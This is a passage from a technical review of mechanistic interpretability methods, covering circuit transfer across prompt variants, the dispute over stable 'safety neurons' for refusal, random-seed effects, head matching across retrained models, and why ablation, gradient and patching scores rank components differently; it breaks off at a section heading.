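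They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. To count a failure, they needed to know how large a drop in faithfulness can be before it means anything, since every score comes from only 200 test prompts and would change somewhat with a different 200. They estimated this noise floor by taking a variant's own circuit, drawing two bootstrap samples of its test prompts, and recording the difference between the two faithfulness scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor, ε, at the 95th percentile of the differences. The circuit from variant i fails on variant j if

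f(circuit j, prompts j) − f(circuit i, prompts j) > max(ε_i, ε_j)

where f is faithfulness. Both terms use the same test prompts, so a variant that is simply harder for the model doesn't produce a failure by itself.

A fixed threshold would work badly here because the floors run from 1.3 percentage points for some sums to 21.9 for some entity-binding prompts, with a median of 5.6. A threshold of 5 points would miss real failures on sums and report false ones on entity binding. In one model, the floor was about 122 points for an entity-binding variant with boxes named by colour. The gap between clean and corrupted scores was too small to divide by, so Rai and colleagues excluded the only pair that involved that variant.

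That left 136 pairs in three models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Sums | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 272 transfers, counting each direction separately, 100 failed. If the circuits were equally good, noise in the test prompts should cause at most about 2.5% of transfers, or seven, to fail. Most of the failures therefore reflect real differences between circuits. The share of pairs that transfer in both directions is 32% across all tasks but 43% without entity binding, which supplies three quarters of the pairs.

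### What a failed transfer means

A circuit can fail on another variant because the model uses a different mechanism there, or because the circuit was already a poor one. The noise floor doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It accounts for variation in the sample of test prompts, but not for the different circuit that another 600 discovery prompts would have produced.

The GPT-2 results on IOI suggest that poor circuits account for some of the one-way failures. The circuit from prompts that begin "When John and Mary" scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the passive sentences' own circuit scored 0.52. The "John and Mary" circuit also beat the dedicated circuits on prompts with a filler sentence (0.89 to 0.56) and with three names (0.68 to 0.56). On the "John and Mary" prompts, the passive circuit scored 13 points lower than the prompts' own circuit. This shortfall disappeared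 when Rai and colleagues scored edges by exact patching instead of integrated gradients. The passive circuit then scored 0.98 on those prompts, and their own circuit scored 0.94.

Circuits did not always transfer between prompts with different word orders. The circuit found on prompts that begin "When Mary and John" scored 0.52 on "John and Mary" prompts, while the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.85. With exact patching the scores were 0.54 and 0.94, so estimation error does not explain the gap. The "John and Mary" circuit did transfer to "When Mary and John" prompts under both methods. This affects the running example because IOI datasets commonly mix the two orders.

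If each circuit fails on the other's prompts, poor circuit quality is a less likely explanation, because each circuit does better than the other on its own variant. Rai and colleagues claim different mechanisms only for the seven pairs where this happens. The shortfalls below are in percentage points.

| Model and pair of variants | First circuit on second variant | Second circuit on first variant | Jaccard |
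|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI: names / letters | 27.0 | 12.7 | 0.30 |
| Llama, IOI: names / letters | 14.2 | 10.1 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, IOI: names / letters | 7.8 | 26.9 | 0.39 |
| Llama, IOI: three names / filler sentence | 6.4 | 24.2 | 0.47 |
| Llama, entity binding: 1st / 8th box | 39.0 | 18.1 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, entity binding: 3rd / 8th box | 53.8 | 12.1 | 0.46 |
| Qwen, entity binding: 4th / 8th box | 30.1 | 5.9 | 0.48 |

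The change from names to letters is the most convincing case. It fails in all three models, and in GPT-2 it also fails both ways with exact patching. One possible reason is that every letter, including the missing one at the end of the prompt, follows the word "Person", which gives the model a pattern to copy that sentences with ordinary names lack. Some other entries are weaker. For example, the circuit for three names fell 6.4 points short on prompts with a filler sentence, compared with a floor of 4.7.

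The entity-binding results look more like a gradual change than a switch between two mechanisms. In Qwen, circuits for neighbouring positions have a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76, and the index falls steadily as the positions get further apart, to 0.41 for the first and eighth boxes. Faithfulness declines similarly. On prompts about the eighth box, the circuit for the first box scores 0.27, while the eighth box's own circuit scores 0.93.

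### How low is an overlap of 0.45?

The median index for the seven pairs is 0.45. This should be compared with the index for two circuits from the same variant, which is also below 1. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts of one variant into two halves and ran the screen on each, the index was 0.580. The two halves share about 73% of their edges, the seven pairs share between 46% and 65%, and random sets share 5%. Changing the variant lowers the overlap, but sampling noise accounts for much of the gap between the median and 1.

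A single split-half figure can't be the ceiling for every task and model. The closest pair of IOI word-order or voice variants in Llama has an index of 0.86, well above 0.580. If each half contained only 300 prompts, circuits from the full 600 should also agree somewhat better than the halves did. A fairer comparison would use a separate split-half figure for each variant and model.

Even with a good ceiling, overlap is a weak guide to whether two circuits can replace each other. The median index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. In Llama, the circuits for sums of two and three numbers have an index of 0.36, lower than six of the seven pairs in the table, but they are interchangeable. Both score 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three.

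Not every rewording disturbs a circuit. All nine sequence-completion pairs transferred both ways, and the paraphrases that Méloux and colleagues tested left an average overlap of 0.80. But researchers can't tell in advance which rewordings are harmless. In GPT-2, swapping two names did more damage than adding a third number to a sum, even though the swap seems like a smaller change.

### Sorting prompts into families

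One remedy is to group the prompts before averaging. Rai and colleagues compute a separate list of edge scores for every prompt and keep only the largest scores, enough to make up 99% of the total. They then compress each list to 20 numbers and cluster the prompts with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items. Each cluster gets its own circuit. In the made-up example, this would separate the prompts of template A, where X ranks first, from those of template B, where Y ranks first.

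In mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from a single task, in all three models. Within IOI, names and letters also separated perfectly in all three models. In GPT-2, the two name orders mostly fell into different clusters, and passive sentences were spread across all of them. In Llama and Qwen, the two orders shared a cluster, and most passive sentences fell into other clusters. How prompts group together therefore depends on both the prompt set and the model, so a grouping that suits GPT-2 may not suit a larger model.

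K-means returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, whether or not the prompts form natural groups, so Rai and colleagues compared their clusters with random groups of the same sizes. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the two variants always fell into different clusters. The clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups gave a clear boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

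Choosing the number of clusters is also a problem. For variants within a task, they set it to the number of variants, which they knew from building the dataset. A researcher with an unlabelled dataset would not know this number, and a standard rule for choosing it automatically gave a median of ten clusters where there were only two or three variants.

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which Rai and colleagues also cite, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) found several circuits for IOI and favour prompt-specific and representative circuits over a single one for the task. Rai and colleagues' adaptation of this work picks the most typical prompt in each cluster and uses that prompt's circuit for the whole cluster. This avoids averaging, but each cluster's circuit then depends on one prompt.

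### The dispute over safety neurons

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and several groups have tried to find the neurons or weights responsible for refusals by scoring them on harmful prompts. If those neurons or weights are a fixed part of the model, different sets of harmful prompts should identify the same ones. Two 2026 papers tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

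Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, applied published methods to ten datasets each. Three of the methods rank small units and keep the top of the list:

- SNIP and Wanda, which the original work uses together, score single weights. SNIP measures the effect on the model's loss and Wanda the effect on the output. The tests used 128 prompts per dataset and four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families.
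- SafeNeuron scores whole rows or columns of weight matrices by how much the model's internal representation changes without them. It keeps those that rank near the top for every harmful prompt. The tests used 200 prompts per dataset and four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.
- NLSR first trains small add-on matrices, known as LoRA weights, to make the model safer, then keeps the largest values in them. The tests used 2,000 prompts per dataset and three base models of similar size.

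Li and colleagues found low to moderate overlap in most settings and concluded that current methods do not reliably find a stable region that does not depend on the dataset.

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for their own method. They record each MLP neuron's highest activation in a prompt, then train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether the prompt is harmful. They select neurons with a positive probe weight that is unusually large for their layer, apparently by at least three standard deviations in the default setting. They tested ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, with about 1 to 15 billion parameters. The sets of neurons selected using two different collections of harmful prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.902 (range 0.839 to 0.949).

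The size of these sets can be calculated from the number of parameters needed to train every selected neuron separately, which is 1.4 million in Llama-3.2-1B. Each neuron in that model has 2,048 input weights, so roughly 700 of its 262,144 neurons are selected, counting the MLP's two input projections separately, as Behrouzi and colleagues do. The same calculation gives about 1,600 of 1.06 million neurons for Qwen2.5-7B. The chance levels in the table are for random sets of the same size.

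| Method | Unit | Set size | Overlap | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weight | 1–9% of each matrix | 0.28–0.46, ten datasets | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wanda | Single weight | 1–9% of each matrix | 0.55–0.72, ten datasets | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column of weights | At most 1,000 or 2,000 per matrix | 0.48–0.62, ten datasets | depends on how many pass the filter |
| NLSR | Single LoRA weight | 20% | 0.01–0.45, ten datasets | about 10⁻⁷ |
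| NeST | MLP neuron | About 0.15–0.3% in two models | 0.84–0.95, two datasets | about 0.001 |

### Why the two papers disagree

The choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason, since SafeNeuron gives 0.48 and NeST gives 0.84 on the same model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

Much of the gap could come from the way the papers measure overlap. Behrouzi and colleagues compare two sets at a time, while Li and colleagues divide the number of members found in all ten sets by the number found in any of them. In the ten-set index, a member missing from even one set counts toward the total but not as shared. Suppose each set has 100 members, of which 93 are in every set and seven are in no other set. The index is then 93/107, or 0.87, for two sets and 93/163, or 0.57, for all ten, which is the figure SafeNeuron gives for Mistral. With 80 constant members, the index is 0.67 for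 two sets and 0.29 for ten, which matches SNIP's result for the smaller Llama-2 model at the 1% cut-off.

Real sets won't divide so neatly into a core and a changing remainder, and pairs could overlap less than in this example, though their average overlap can't be lower than the ten-way figure. The example does show that a ten-way index of 0.57 is compatible with a large stable core. The index can't be expected to settle at a high value as datasets are added, because even with 93 constant members out of 100, it would fall to 0.12 over a hundred datasets.

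The overlap also depends on the scoring rule. SNIP and Wanda rank the same weights in the same models on the same datasets, but Wanda's overlap between datasets is much higher. This is probably because Wanda multiplies the size of each weight, which is the same for every dataset, by the typical size of its input. SNIP also depends on a gradient, which can change a great deal from one set of prompts to another. A ranking by weight size alone would be the same for every dataset, but it would not measure how much each weight matters for safety.

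A probe weight also measures something different from the effect of removing a component. It shows that a neuron's activation helps to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it doesn't show that the model uses the neuron to refuse. Behrouzi and colleagues interpret their neurons as related to both recognising harm and refusing, but the overlap figures alone can't distinguish between these two roles. A model may well use the same neurons every time to recognise harmful topics but a more variable set to refuse.

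Behrouzi and colleagues also kept the same harmless prompts, which were general reasoning questions, when they changed the harmful ones. A neuron that responds to any practical request but not to reasoning questions could therefore pass the test with both harmful collections. Replacing the harmless prompts as well would be a harder test of stability.

Li and colleagues also ran each method on harmless prompts and removed the components it selected from every safety set. The overlap between safety sets fell from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19 for SafeNeuron, and from 0.55–0.72 to 0.25–0.37 for Wanda. Evidently, the model also uses many of the components that stayed the same across datasets for harmless requests. The remaining components were more specific to safety, at least according to the method, but varied much more across datasets.

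NLSR gives the lowest figure in the table, 0.01 for Mistral. Even this is far above the chance level for ten sets, but it may be weak evidence about the model itself. LoRA represents a change to a weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, and many different pairs have the same product. Two training runs could therefore make nearly the same change to the model while the largest values in their smaller matrices are in different places.

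### Seeds, sources and types of harm

Both papers checked the effect of random seeds, in different ways. Li and colleagues drew one of the ten datasets for SNIP and Wanda five times, using a different seed each time. The overlap barely changed, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.006 in the Llama-2 models. This is a weak test, because the other nine datasets stayed the same each time.

Behrouzi and colleagues retrained the probe on the same prompts, changing only the seed. The index averaged 0.768 and was lowest for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.633. In nine of the ten models, retraining changed the selection more than switching to another harmful collection did. This would make sense if both collections were tested with the same seed, because the comparison would then exclude training noise. Two laboratories with different prompts and different seeds should expect an index below 0.902, or around 0.7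 if the two effects are independent. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the variation between seeds mainly to redundant neurons and neurons near the threshold.

In the ten-dataset tests, the overlap clearly depended on the source of the prompts. Nine of the datasets were samples from one large collection, and the tenth was the one used by the original method. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, with components for harmless requests removed, the overlap fell by 3.3% when the last dataset added was the ninth sample from the large collection, and by 23.7% when it was the original method's dataset. Testing only samples from the large collection would have made the region look almost stable.

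Li and colleagues then built datasets that each contained a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar content gave more similar sets of weights, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The stronger correlations come from the ten possible pairs of five types of harm. Each type appears in four pairs, so the evidence is weaker than ten independent comparisons would be.

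A fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a block of consecutive layers. It first finds the layers where the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts begin to diverge. Li and colleagues repeated this step with ten sets of harmful prompts and got closely similar results in four models. The second step is meant to find the block's exact upper boundary by scaling the weights of candidate layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original refusal counts, and the boundary differed across three sets of questions. In Llama-3-8B, the refusal counts peaked at layers 13, 16 and 28 of 32.

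## What do random seeds change?

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so two runs with the same seed make the same random choices. When researchers report that a ranking was stable over five seeds, the value of that result depends on what the seed controlled.

| What the seed controls | Same model in every run? | What disagreement indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts or other samples the researcher uses | Yes | The averages are too noisy to settle the order |
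| Where the fitting of a mask or probe starts | Yes | The fitting can end in different places |
| How the model itself trains or fine-tunes | No | The models may really differ |

In the first two cases there is only one model, so a component's average patching score over all possible prompts has one true value. If two rankings by that score put the same two heads in opposite orders, at least one ranking is wrong. When the training seed differs, the rankings describe different models, so they can both be right.

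### Seeds that leave the model unchanged

Changing the seed that draws the prompts produces ordinary sampling noise, which can be small compared with the effect of other analytic choices. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) lists the heads that its method selected under different arrangements of the prompt. In each of the three fixed arrangements, all five seeds gave exactly the same heads, probably only because the seed had little to change. In the random arrangement, the three listed sets contained six to eight heads and had pairwise Jaccard indices of 0.56, 0.67 and 0.86. The choice of arrangement mattered far more than the seed, since one fixed arrangement gave a single head and another gave 12 heads that did not include it.

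The seed also determines which heads researchers ablate as a random control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated such a control with eight more seeds in OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B. The results stayed within about one percentage point of each other in OLMo, but depended mainly on which heads were selected in Pythia. The paper recommends using at least five seeds whenever a control has a large effect or an effect in an unexpected direction.

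Exact patching involves no fitting, so a random seed can only change which prompts are used. Fitting a learned mask or a probe typically starts from random values or goes through the prompts in random order, so the seed can also affect the fit. If two components can do the same job and the training objective penalises each component kept, the optimiser may keep whichever one had an early advantage. Behrouzi and colleagues also found that the safety neurons selected by their probes changed with the seed.

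Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared noise from the scoring method with noise from training. They ranked 30 input features of a breast cancer dataset by SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, and called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. The version of SHAP they used for neural networks relies on random background samples. When they redrew those samples 20 times for one fixed network, 11% of the 435 pairs were unstable. With 200 background samples instead of 50, the share fell to 4%. When they trained 20 networks from different seeds, 87% of the pairs were unstable.

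One seed often controls several of these steps at once. In a test with decision-tree models on the same data, Caraker and colleagues found that 37% of pairs were unstable when the split into training and test data also changed with each seed, and 23% when all models shared one split. A researcher who uses one seed for the whole pipeline can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

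### Fine-tuning the same model five times

In an early study of training seeds, *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 Google model with 144 heads, on nine language tasks with five seeds per task. The seed set the starting weights of a small task-specific layer. All runs began from the same pretrained weights, so a head's number referred to the same starting head in every run.

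They multiplied each head's output by a mask value ξ, which is 1 for a working head and 0 for a removed one, and scored the head by

score = average over inputs of |∂(loss)/∂ξ|

In each round they removed the 10% of heads with the lowest scores, along with one MLP block, and then scored the rest again. They continued as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance. On average, about half the heads remained.

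To compare the survivors across seeds, they used Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the average share of heads that are either kept under both of two seeds or removed under both. P_e is the agreement expected if the heads were chosen at random for every seed, which is p² + (1 − p)² if a share p is kept each time. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

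The kappa values ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across the tasks. If half the heads survive, two seeds would agree on 50% of the heads by chance, and these kappa values correspond to agreement on 57.5% and 66%. The Jaccard indices of the surviving sets are then about 0.40 and 0.49, compared with 0.33 for random halves. The seeds therefore agree only a little more than chance would predict. Prasanna and colleagues also report that Cochran's Q test did not find the five sets significantly similar, but kappa is better evidence because that test compares how many heads each seed keeps, not which ones.

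Their explanation is that most heads had low and nearly equal scores, so removing any of them would have worked about equally well. Suppose 80 of the 144 heads differ in score by less than the variation between seeds. If the first round removes 14 of these 80 effectively at random, two seeds will have only two or three removed heads in common on average.

The procedure can then amplify the difference. If two heads do the same job, removing one makes the other more important, so the remaining head is likely to survive every later round. A tiny difference in the first round can therefore determine which head ends up in the final set.

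The ranking still contained information about each fine-tuned model. On a sentiment task, the surviving components scored 84% without further training, while random selections of the same size scored 69%. But after both were fine-tuned again, the surviving components scored 87% and the random selections 89%. The extra training lets other components learn the task, so the second comparison measures what BERT's components could do rather than what the original fine-tuned model used them for.

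Even survival under all five seeds was weak evidence that a component was especially important. Prasanna and colleagues built small networks from only the heads and MLP blocks that survived every time. On six of the nine tasks, equally small networks made from other components did nearly as well after fine-tuning.

### Why head 7 of layer 5 has no counterpart by number

Comparing two models that start from different random weights poses an additional problem, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. Swapping all the weights of heads 3 and 7 in layer 5, including those that carry their outputs into the residual stream, changes the heads' numbers but leaves the function the model computes exactly the same. A layer with 12 heads has about 479 million such orderings. The neurons in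 an MLP block can also be reordered without changing the function.

The random seed affects which attention head in a layer learns a particular job. If exactly one of the 12 heads in layer 5 does that job in each of two independently trained models, the chance that it has the same number in both is one in 12. Lists of head numbers from the two models would therefore differ even if the models worked in exactly the same way.

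Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes other ways to decide whether two heads correspond. They can do the same thing, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same time in training, connect to similar components, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. He tested depth and timing on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training seeds for each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. His score for a head is the average share of attention that each token gives to the one before it:

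R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), for i = 2, …, n

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j in a sentence of n tokens.

The highest-scoring head in each model developed on a very similar schedule. Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the top score across all seeds and sizes. The positions of these heads varied considerably more. A researcher can expect a new Pythia model of this size to contain a previous-token head, but can predict its layer less reliably. As Trott acknowledges, an attention pattern alone doesn't establish what a head does for the model.

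### How stable are matched heads?

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of matching to all heads. They trained 24 small designs 50 times each. These designs had two, four or eight layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, and some had no MLP blocks. The team also trained GPT-2 small five times with each of two optimisers, for a total of 1,210 models.

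Their measure compares attention patterns and ignores head numbers. For a head h in one model, they

1. compute the cosine similarity between its attention matrix and that of every head in the same layer of a second model, averaged over 100 prompts;
2. keep the highest of these similarities;
3. repeat this with every other model of the same design and average the results.

A stability of 1 means that every other model has a head with the same attention pattern in that layer. In a design with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were also the least stable in the other deep designs, including GPT-2 small. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so heads moving to a different layer explains little of the instability.

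A stability of 0.70 is difficult to interpret without a baseline, because attention values are never negative and even unrelated heads have a positive similarity. Take a head that always attends to the previous token and one that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. On a prompt of n tokens their cosine similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n)

assuming that the first token attends to itself. This gives 0.68 for five tokens but 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to more variable interactions between tokens. Some of the fall could simply come from this lower baseline.

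Heads in the middle layers were the most distinct, while those in early and late layers resembled their neighbours. Several heads can match the same head in another model, so a head with a common pattern has more possible good matches than a specialised one. The dip in the middle layers shows that an exact counterpart is harder to find there, but the other models may still have the same function and divide it among their heads differently.

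The dip would matter less if the unstable heads were unimportant. Bali and colleagues ablated each head with zeros and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with stability. The correlations tended to become more negative with depth, so in deeper layers the less stable heads were increasingly the ones whose ablation raised perplexity most. However, they describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. In a layer with eight heads, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. This evidence therefore does not fully support their statement that the most critical components may be the hardest to replicate.

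Training choices made a clearer difference. Replacing the standard optimiser Adam with AdamW, which applies a separate weight decay that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads more stable and hardly changed perplexity. The gain in stability was clear in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, but small in the shallow models with MLP blocks.

The suggested explanation is that large weights cause instability. In all 18 designs with at least four layers, layers with larger query weights were less stable on average, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.96. The eight two-layer designs can't add evidence, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. But larger query weights also tend to produce sharper attention, and two sharp patterns that differ have a lower cosine similarity than two diffuse ones. Weight decay may therefore make models learn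 more similar heads, or it may only raise the similarity score by making their attention more diffuse.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads in these models. Bali and colleagues used a different measure for the residual stream, which ignores rotations of the vectors, so the size of the gap means little. Still, the result is consistent with models that build similar totals from different individual contributions.

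### Why no ranking can suit every retrained model

Caraker and colleagues prove that some disagreement between retrained models is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns input features that are collinear, or strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. They define three properties that one might want from a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance score in that model.
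- It is stable if it is the same for every trained model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, without ties.

The premise, which they call the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a collinear group, one model gives j the higher score and another gives it to k. No ranking can then have all three properties:

1. Choose a model f that scores j higher and a model f′ that scores k higher.
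2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. Suppose it is j.
3. A stable ranking also puts j first for f′.
4. A ranking that is faithful to f′ has to put k first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking starts with k instead, the same contradiction arises with f.

The proof is short and relies mostly on its premise, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. Suppose two features play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping the two inputs of a trained model gives an equally accurate model in which the two features have exchanged scores. A training procedure with no built-in preference should produce each version equally often, so any fixed order of the two features would be right for only half the models.

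Correlated features can still keep a stable order if their importance clearly differs. In the breast cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between tree models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped ranks in only 2%.

Giving up any one of the three properties resolves the contradiction. Caraker and colleagues give up completeness by averaging the scores over many models and reporting interchangeable features as tied.

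They also ran a small check on a language model, fine-tuning DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on 2,000 sentences from a sentiment dataset with five seeds. They scored each token in ten test sentences by the average attention it received. Of the pairs of neighbouring tokens, 14.5% were unstable, including "not" and "bad". The percentage was the same whether fine-tuning lasted one pass through the data or three.

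With only five models, a pair exceeds the 10% threshold if even one model disagrees. If neighbouring tokens were interchangeable, all five models would agree on only one pair in 16, and about 94% of pairs would be unstable. Only 14.5% were, which suggests that most neighbouring tokens have a definite order that fine-tuning from shared weights preserves. Adding random noise to the attention weights made 88% of pairs unstable, but a model with added noise may not perform as well as a trained one, so this is weaker evidence of what retraining would do.

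### Does the theorem apply to components?

Caraker and colleagues call the DistilBERT result preliminary and say that a formal theorem for transformer attention would need different axioms and definitions. Attention weights don't satisfy their assumption that importance is proportional to how much a model uses a feature, and tokens don't form collinear groups as features do. However, the four steps above don't use the proportionality assumption. They require only two items that keep their identity from model to model, and two models in which those items rank in opposite orders. Whether the argument applies to components depends on how a researcher compares them.

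The theorem doesn't apply to a single fixed model, which is what most circuit research examines. There is no second model in which the order could be reversed, so the theorem can't explain why rankings change with the prompts or the scoring method.

The premise holds almost automatically when researchers compare independently trained models by head number. Swapping two heads within a layer leaves what the model computes unchanged but exchanges the scores at those two numbers, even if the heads have nothing in common. This impossibility concerns only the labels, so it disappears once researchers match heads by what they do.

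After components are matched across models, whether their order stays the same depends on their roles. A duplicate token head and an S-inhibition head do different jobs, so symmetry gives no reason to expect their order to reverse. Three name mover heads that do the same job are more like collinear features. A researcher may be unable to tell which of them corresponds to which in another model, and any order among them is then arbitrary, although the group may still rank reliably above other groups.

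The theorem is most likely to matter for fine-tuned copies of one model. Heads can be matched across the copies, but because the copies share pretrained weights, researchers can't simply appeal to symmetry and have to measure whether the order of two heads reverses. The low kappa values for BERT suggest that it does for many pairs, since pruning kept different heads under different seeds. However, survival after repeated pruning only indirectly reflects the order of the scores. A direct test would be to fine-tune several copies, score the heads on the same large set of prompts, and look for pairs whose order reverses by more than the sampling error.

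## Why do different methods rank the same components differently?

Two methods can rank the same model's components in opposite orders, even with the same prompts and no randomness. Both rankings can be right, because ablation, gradients and patching measure different things. Their scores are certain to agree only when the output is a plain sum of what each component contributes.

### Five scores for one component

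Consider a model whose output is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the contributions of two components. Both contributions are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Because the output can't exceed 1, either component can produce all of it alone. Five common methods score a as follows, if a loss from ablation counts as a positive score:

- Ablation sets a to 0 and leaves b at 1. The output stays at 1, so a scores 0.
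- The gradient on the clean prompt is 0, because a + b is 2 and a slight change in a leaves the output at its cap.
- Integrated gradients raise a and b together from 0 to 1. The output rises until both reach one half and then stays flat, so the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5.
- The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, switches the components on one at a time and averages over every possible order. Component a adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which gives 0.5.
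- Restoring a alone in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, so a scores 1.

All five scores are correct. Removing a doesn't change the output as long as b is present, but a alone can produce the full output if b is missing. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the credit between a and b, so their scores add up to the total output of 1.

Since a and b always tie, this model is too small to show a change in ranking. Let the output be

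min(1, a + b) + 0.3c + d · e

where all five contributions are again 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Component c works independently, while d and e achieve nothing without each other.

| Method | What it measures | a | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Loss when only this component is missing | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Gradient | Effect of a slight change, scaled up | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
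| Integrated gradients | Average effect while all components rise together | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | Average contribution over all orders | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Restoring | Gain when only this component is present | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

Ablation ranks d first and a last, while restoring components in the corrupted run ranks a first and d last. A researcher who wants to switch off a behaviour by removing one component should use the ablation score, and one who wants to know which component can produce the behaviour on its own should use the restoration score.

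Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree. If b contributes only 0.5 on the clean prompt, a scores 2/3 by integrated gradients and 3/4 by the Shapley value.

Methods with the same name can also compute different scores. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) applies integrated gradients to neurons by scaling a neuron's activation from zero up to its normal value. If everything else in the model stays at its normal value, component a scores 0 under this version, not 0.5. This version then gives the same score as ablation with zeros, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change, but it takes more computation. Some of the differences between attribution-patching methods also come from the choice of path.

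### Self-repair

Self-repair (also called the hydra effect) causes the same disagreement in real models, such as when backup heads fill in for ablated name movers. This differs slightly from the example above because a backup head does very little until the name mover is gone.

A simple formula captures this. Let a name mover contribute a, and let its backup contribute

r · x · (1 − a)

where x is 1 if the prompt contains the information that both heads use and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the share of the loss that the backup makes good. On the clean prompt, a and x are both 1, so the backup contributes nothing and the total is 1.

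If r is 0.7, ablating the name mover lowers the total from 1 to 0.7, so the head scores 0.3. Its gradient is also 0.3, because any increase in a reduces what the backup adds. Integrated gradients give 0.65 if a rises in step with x. Restoring the name mover in the corrupted run gives 1, because the backup has no information to use in that run. With complete repair (r = 1), the four scores are, in the same order, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, as they were for component a.

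The backup head is even easier to miss because it contributes nothing on either the clean or the corrupted prompt. A method that swaps or compares the head's outputs on those two prompts therefore gives it a score of zero. Its effect appears only when a researcher ablates it together with the name mover, which lowers the total from 0.7 to 0.

Direct logit attribution avoids this problem. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose attention heads. The method computes how far a head's own output pushes the final vector towards a given token, ignoring normalisation. The name mover therefore gets its full contribution of 1, whatever the backup would have done without it. But an S-inhibition head can score close to zero, because it influences the answer through later heads.

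Redundancy can also hide components without any repair. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in six layers that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They tested them on 8,000 prompts that end in this article, measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the normal prediction:

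- Zeroing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.
- Keeping only these six and four neurons that are important for many kinds of prompt, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave a median of just 0.053.
- Zeroing any one of the six did almost no damage.

Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. Five votes lead to nearly the same prediction as six, so a screen that ablates one neuron at a time would give all six neurons a low score, even though the group has a large effect. The remaining neurons don't have to change what they do to compensate, whereas a backup head does.

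### What replaces the component

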